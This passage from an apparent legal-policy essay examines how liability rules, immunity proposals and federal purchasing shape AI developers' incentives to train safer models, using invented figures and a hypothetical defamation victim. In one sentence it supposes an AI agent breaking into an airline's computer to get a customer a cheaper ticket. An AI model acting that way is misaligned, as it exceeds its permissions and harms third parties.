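If developers did less refusal training mainly because it is easy to remove, we would expect them to put more effort into safeguards that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues find that filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can have a more lasting effect, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, doesn't. OpenAI and Moonshot removed some dangerous material from their training data. This fits a concern about tampering better than a wish to avoid shaping their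 models, although later tests found that OpenAI's filtering had little effect.

### What data could separate the explanations?

A researcher would need to measure the models directly, because a developer's documentation can understate or overstate its safety work. One useful measure would be how often a model avoids making unsupported accusations when asked about a private person. The researcher should test the downloaded weights without any filters and compare them with the same company's hosted model, also without filters if the company allowed it.

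The researcher could then look for a change after an important ruling by comparing developers who have a lot to lose in the court's jurisdiction with similar developers who don't. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because the whole industry changes so quickly. Mistral, for instance, announced its moderation service about two weeks after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, but it had probably been building the service for months.

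Suppose an American appeals court rules that training a model's values makes the developer liable for the model's false accusations. The invented figures below give the share of test questions on which models avoid making a false accusation.

| Developers | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to American lawsuits | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Not exposed | 65% | 68% | +3 points |

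Write *E* for the exposed group and *U* for the unexposed group. The estimated effect of the ruling is the difference between the two changes:

**Effect = (*E*after − *E*before) − (*U*after − *U*before)**

**Effect = (60 − 70) − (68 − 65) = −13 percentage points**

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. That assumption would be doubtful if the unexposed developers were all Chinese. Brand and Lambert note that in October 2026 China proposed controls on exporting AI technology and the United States restricted federal purchases from DeepSeek. Either measure could affect what Chinese developers release. European or non-profit developers might make a better comparison, but there are few of them.

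Comparing types of harm would provide another test. Defamation law depends heavily on what a company knew, so fear of liability should affect work on false accusations, especially about public figures, more than work on biological weapons. Cost cutting would probably affect both. A desire for customisable models should mostly reduce habits that get in customers' way, such as a fixed tone or unnecessary refusals. A legal motive would become much more plausible if a company kept improving its weapons safeguards but stopped testing for false claims about politicians soon after a ruling on actual malice.

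Internal records could show whether a particular company shaped its models less to avoid liability. A budget might show that the company cancelled safety training because of the cost, or an email might show that its lawyers advised against it. Lawyers' advice is usually confidential in American lawsuits, so the most revealing documents may be the hardest to obtain. Researchers could instead ask former employees about decisions not to release a tuned model, or any model at all, since a table of releases can't include models that a company kept to itself.

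## How could the law avoid discouraging safety work?

Congress has already tried to protect online services that moderate content. Under Section 230(c)(2), they aren't liable for voluntary, good-faith steps to restrict access to material they consider obscene, harassing, excessively violent or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is legal. Henderson and colleagues point out that, unlike the better-known immunity for other people's content, this protection applies no matter who created the material. It could therefore cover a model's own output.

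As written, it mostly protects a company from people who object to a removal. If a filter blocks a novelist's murder scene, the novelist can't win damages for the blocking. Maria Holt, the bookkeeper in the invented example, objects instead that the filter let an accusation through.

### Reading Section 230(c)(2) more broadly

Henderson and colleagues propose a reading that would help a developer in more cases. They argue that if a developer "would not otherwise face liability" for its system's design, its good-faith efforts to remove false speech should not make it liable. For example, a developer might have a system that mostly quotes other people's web pages and adds some linking text of its own. If the developer trains it to keep useful passages and drop dangerous ones, a court might decide that the developer now shares responsibility for the whole answer. Under the proposed reading,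 the developer could argue that it was only restricting access to objectionable material, and so keep its immunity.

They doubt that the argument would work for a model trained on messages that the company wrote by hand, and they expect courts to protect only some generative models. The condition that the developer "would not otherwise face liability" also excludes most chatbots, because a developer probably has no immunity for text its model composes. The proposal would therefore mostly help systems that quote existing text and do little for the assistants that people mainly use.

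The statute's wording is another difficulty. Volokh and Adam Candeub, also a law professor, have argued that "otherwise objectionable" covers only the kinds of speech that telecommunications law traditionally regulated, as the other items on the list do. Henderson and colleagues reply that the text contains no such limit, and that telecommunications law could regulate defamation anyway.

If courts accepted the proposal, they might apply it too generously. Many courts have deferred almost completely to companies' judgment of what is objectionable, and one federal court in California resolved all doubts in favour of immunity. With that much deference, a developer could describe nearly any training as an attempt to make its model less objectionable.

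The proposal might also prevent some safety records from being used to prove what a company knew. Rule 407 does this only for measures taken after an injury. The proposal shouldn't protect a company that found its model lying repeatedly and did nothing about it, since ignoring a test result isn't an effort to remove the behavior.

A remedy based on Section 230 also depends on Congress keeping the section. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026 that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

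### Article 7 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has a similar rule for services that host or transmit other people's content. Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a service doesn't lose its exemption from liability "solely because" it voluntarily looks for or removes illegal content, as long as it acts in good faith and diligently. According to the Act's recitals, diligence includes acting objectively and proportionately, and guarding against wrongful removals. Article 7 requires more of a service than Section 230(c)(2) does, and it covers only illegal content rather than whatever the company finds objectionable.

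Under Article 7, a host can search its site without losing the exemption for everything on it, but if it finds a libel and leaves it up, it may lose the exemption for that post. That risk still gives hosts some reason not to search.

A chatbot's answers probably never qualify for the hosting exemption, so Article 7 does little for AI developers directly, but its wording would adapt well. A legislature could bar courts from attributing an output to a developer, or inferring that the developer knew of a danger, solely because it had tested or trained its model to prevent that kind of harm. Because of the word "solely", a claimant could still use as evidence a warning that the developer had ignored.

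### The RISE Act

Some American legislators would instead offer developers immunity in return for disclosure. The *RISE Act of 2025*, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress that June, would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to do three things:

- publish a model card describing its data sources, tests, intended uses, limitations and safeguards
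- publish a model specification, which the bill defines to include the system prompt, any constitution used in training, and the instructions given to human raters
- give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure, it would have 30 days to update the documents. If it missed the deadline and the omission caused a later injury, it would lose its immunity.

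Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Lummis's bill would override state liability law in the cases it covers. PYMNTS contrasts the bill with a moratorium Congress was then considering, which would also have blocked state rules on AI design.

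To qualify for protection under the bill, a developer would have to publish some of the best evidence that it shaped its model's values. A developer that had written a detailed constitution would then have a reason to publish it instead of worrying about how a claimant might use it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their specifications, but companies usually keep their instructions to raters confidential, so developers seeking protection would have to reveal more than they do now about how they choose a model's values.

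However, the bill grants developers immunity for describing their safety work, whether or not they have done any. The developer of a base model could publish a nearly empty specification and an honest model card that listed few safeguards, and receive the same immunity as a company that had spent a year making its model safer. The bill requires the card to be as rigorous as those of industry peers, but sets no such standard for the model itself. A claimant would have to show that selling such a model to doctors was reckless.

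The 30-day deadline creates a smaller problem. For a new kind of failure, the period begins when the developer discovers it, so a developer that stops looking has fewer deadlines to meet. The immunity would also apply to claims by outsiders as well as by clients. If a lawyer used a chatbot to check Holt's background for a client and the chatbot invented the theft, Holt could lose her claim against the developer, even though she had never seen the documentation or chosen the lawyer. She might still be able to sue the lawyer for repeating the accusation.

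PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in committee in June 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, filed it as SB 3444 in February 2026. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to either publish both a safety and security protocol and a transparency report, agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security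 requirements, or make a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because companies would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement (Fortune, 2026). Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability.

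His criticism is fair for a company that qualified by publishing documents. The European route could be stricter, since EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But the official summary mentions only agreeing to be bound by those requirements.

SB 3444 would also have made a company's knowledge more important than it is in a negligence case. If only recklessness counts, a developer that tests its model, learns that it could help someone build a weapon and releases it anyway faces more legal risk than one that ran few tests. The bill could therefore have discouraged developers from investigating catastrophic risks, just as the law already discourages investigation in defamation cases brought by public figures. Strict requirements for the contents of the published protocol might have prevented this, and a court could treat deliberate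 ignorance as recklessness.

In late March the bill was in committee with a deadline of 24 April, and it doesn't appear to have become law. Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks and makes Illinois the first American state to require them to hire independent auditors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The new law grants developers no such immunity, and Capitol Wolf reports that amendments made clear that it creates no civil liability. A person injured by a model in Illinois still has to rely on ordinary law.

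### Liability for every design

The opposite remedy is to hold developers liable on the same terms whether or not they shaped their models. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed this in the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill to create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A developer would be liable if it didn't take reasonable care with the product's design or warnings, if the product didn't match an express promise, or if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In that last case, the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

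The bill's definition of design covers the choice of training data, fine-tuning and testing, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the product. A base model therefore has a design that its developer is responsible for, and the developer couldn't excuse a harmful output by saying that nobody had taught the model to produce it.

The bill also protects some work by companies that use another developer's model. Such a company becomes liable as a developer if it makes a substantial modification, but a change that "solely reduces or mitigates" a risk doesn't count as one. So a hospital could add refusals to a model without becoming responsible for the whole design. The word "solely" might cause disputes, because training that reduces a risk often changes a model's tone or usefulness too.

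Unlike traditional product liability, the bill covers financial and reputational injury, so Maria Holt could bring a claim. The Supreme Court's constitutional rules on defamation would probably still require her to prove fault, even if Congress imposed strict liability. The bill also doesn't mention Section 230, so a developer could still claim immunity where someone else supplied the harmful content. In those cases, the law might still treat shaped and unshaped models differently.

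A claimant normally has to identify a reasonable alternative design, but the bill attaches this requirement to the negligence claim, and whether it also applies to strict liability is unclear. The bill would cover lawsuits filed after it passed even if the injury happened earlier, which the National Law Review says could be unfair. A developer can't redesign a model it released three years ago, so liability for old injuries compensates victims without improving the products that hurt them. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* listed this bill, too, as in committee, and it faces the same January deadline.

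Newer proposals focus on AI agents. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this liability regime ambitious. The same draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards.

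Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, a developer couldn't escape liability by pointing to a specification that forbade the action, because the rule applies when a model does something unintended. If an agent broke into an airline's computer to get a customer a cheaper ticket, the airline wouldn't need to argue about whether the break-in reflected the developer's values. Liability would depend largely on whose intentions counted, because a customer who orders an attack intends it, though the developer doesn't.

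Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. When the sponsors published an outline in November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so the liability rule could change before a vote.

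The proposals would affect Holt's claim in different ways:

| Rule or proposal | What the developer gets | What it must do | Effect on Holt's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(2), read broadly | No added liability for cleaning up | Act in good faith | Little, because the accusation was new text |
| Digital Services Act, Article 7 | Keeps its exemption as a host | Act in good faith and diligently | None, because it isn't acting as a host |
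| RISE Act | Immunity for errors in professional work | Publish a model card and specification, and document limitations | Could end it, but only if a professional was serving a client |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for catastrophes it didn't cause recklessly or intentionally | Publish a safety protocol and report | None |
| AI LEAD Act | No new immunity | Supply a safe design and adequate warnings, and keep its promises | Gives her a federal claim, subject to the First Amendment |
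| SAFE AI Act draft | No known immunity | Meet federal safety standards | Unclear, since an accusation may not count as an action |

### What equal treatment does to the incentive

In the formula for expected liability, *N* × *p* × *D*, equal treatment of shaped and unshaped models keeps the chance of liability (*p*) and the damages (*D*) the same. Only the number of harmful outputs changes, from *N* to *N*′. The amount that shaping saves the developer is then:

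**Saving = (*N* × *p* × *D*) − (*N*′ × *p* × *D*) = (*N* − *N*′) × *p* × *D***

The saving is positive whenever shaping prevents any harmful outputs and *p* isn't zero, but its size depends on *p*. In this invented example, shaping reduces the harmful outputs from 1,000 to 100, and damages are $1 million each.

| Legal rule | Unshaped model | Shaped model | Saving from shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
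| Near-immunity for the unshaped model only (0.01% against 10%) | $100,000 | $10 million | −$9.9 million |
| Near-immunity for both (0.01%) | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Ordinary liability for both (10%) | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |

Applying either ordinary liability or broad immunity to all models, whether or not the developer shaped their values, would remove the penalty for shaping. But if shaping costs $5 million, only ordinary liability, of these two rules, gives the developer a financial reason to do it. Under broad immunity, shaping would depend on whether customers demanded it, a regulator required it or the company felt morally obliged to do it.

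Even ordinary liability may be too weak. If each harmful output does $1 million of damage, shaping prevents $900 million of damage but saves the company only $90 million, because most victims never win a case. The company would turn down a $200 million safety programme, even though the programme would prevent far more damage than it cost. This is one argument for strict liability, which raises *p* by removing the need to prove carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that would go further for catastrophes by not requiring victims of frontier models to prove negligence or a defect. In its summary of the bill, the institute argues that victims can't prove what happened when the company holds the evidence about design and training.

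Equal treatment doesn't require the same *p* for every product. Under negligence law, a jury should be less likely to find against a careful developer, which gives the developer another reason to shape its model well.

### The cost to small and open developers

Suppose a small company has a hundredth of the large company's users. Shaping would reduce its harmful outputs from ten to one, which would save it $900,000 under ordinary liability. Writing examples and running tests might still cost $5 million, since much of that work is the same however many people use the model. The small company would do better to use safeguards that others have published, or to leave the model unshaped and accept the risk.

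A developer with only $500,000 can't pay more than that in damages, so the threat of larger claims hardly affects its decisions. The AI LEAD Act addresses this by making the business that deploys a model liable for the model's design when the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The victim is then more likely to receive compensation, but a hospital choosing between models would have a strong reason to avoid small and foreign developers. Requiring insurance would also protect victims but would add another fixed cost.

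Strict liability could also discourage open developers from releasing models. The Institute for Law & AI answers the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation by saying that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer works best for a company that also collects the benefits. For example, a model might be worth $50 million to its users and cause $10 million in liability even after careful shaping. A company that charges $20 million for access would release it. A charity that gives it away would earn nothing and have to raise the $10 million, so it might not release the model, even though the public would be better off if it did.

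The AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free or open-source models. Congress could add one, as the EU has for software supplied outside a commercial activity, but someone injured by a free model would then have a weaker claim. An exemption based on whether the developer charged money would at least not reward developers for shaping their models less.

The present rules can also hurt small businesses. The Future of Life Institute complains that large developers use contracts to pass liability to companies that can't properly test the underlying model. The AI LEAD Act would make such terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited a developer's liability. Another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills (2026) would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model.

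### How courts treat franchises

American courts have decades of experience with companies that impose standards on businesses they don't run. A franchisor such as McDonald's owns a brand and lets independent owners, the franchisees, operate restaurants under it. The franchisor needs detailed rules so that customers get the same product everywhere, and trademark law requires it to control quality. If those rules made it liable for everything a franchisee's staff did, it would have reason to impose fewer.

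In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen* (2004), an employee left his shift at a franchised Arby's in Wisconsin and shot two people, killing one. The survivor and the dead man's estate argued that Arby's was responsible for its franchisee's poor supervision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a franchisor is liable for a franchisee's negligence only if it controls, or has the right to control, the day-to-day operation of the specific part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Arby's general standards for quality and operations weren't enough. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), in which a franchisee's employee said her supervisor had sexually harassed her. Domino's wasn't liable despite its extensive rules about pizza, because the franchisee hired and disciplined the staff.

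More specific control can lead to a different result. In *Miller v. McDonald's* (1997), a woman in Oregon said she had bitten into a sapphire in a Big Mac. An appeals court let her claim against McDonald's go to a jury, partly because the company prescribed precise methods for handling and preparing food and her injury came from that part of the business.

A court could use the same approach when one company develops a model and another adapts it. Suppose a background-check firm instructs a model to always report something damaging about job applicants. The developer's general rules on honesty and tone wouldn't make it responsible for that instruction. But if the developer had written the rules for reporting criminal accusations and required the firm to use them, it would have controlled the part of the product that hurt Holt.

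This approach protects general standards better than safety measures aimed at a particular danger. A franchisor that takes over security at its restaurants may become liable for a robbery, so it has some reason to give security advice instead of setting binding rules. A developer might likewise let its customers decide how to handle accusations. To prevent this, a legislature could provide that a required safety measure isn't by itself evidence of control, but keep the developer liable if the measure was badly designed.

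The franchise comparison also helps little when the developer runs the chatbot itself. A franchisee is a separate business that makes its own decisions and that a victim can sue. No such business stands between OpenAI and a user of ChatGPT, and the franchise cases don't excuse a company from liability for a defective product it supplies.

### Pressure from federal purchasing

The government can influence a model's values through its purchasing as well as through liability. In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in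 a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

The word "intentionally" makes deliberate shaping riskier than bias that a model picks up from its training data. A company that trains its model to take a position on a disputed moral question might lose a contract, while one whose base model leans the same way by accident could say it had encoded nothing. But a seller can't comply simply by leaving its model unshaped, because the order also requires accuracy, and a raw text predictor often produces false statements.

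The order lets a company disclose its choices by sharing its system prompt, specifications or test results. The RISE Act offers a similar bargain, but the reward there is immunity rather than a federal contract. A company worried about losing government business might also choose blander values for the single model it sells to everyone. Changing the liability rules wouldn't remove this pressure, because a company can lose a contract without harming anybody.
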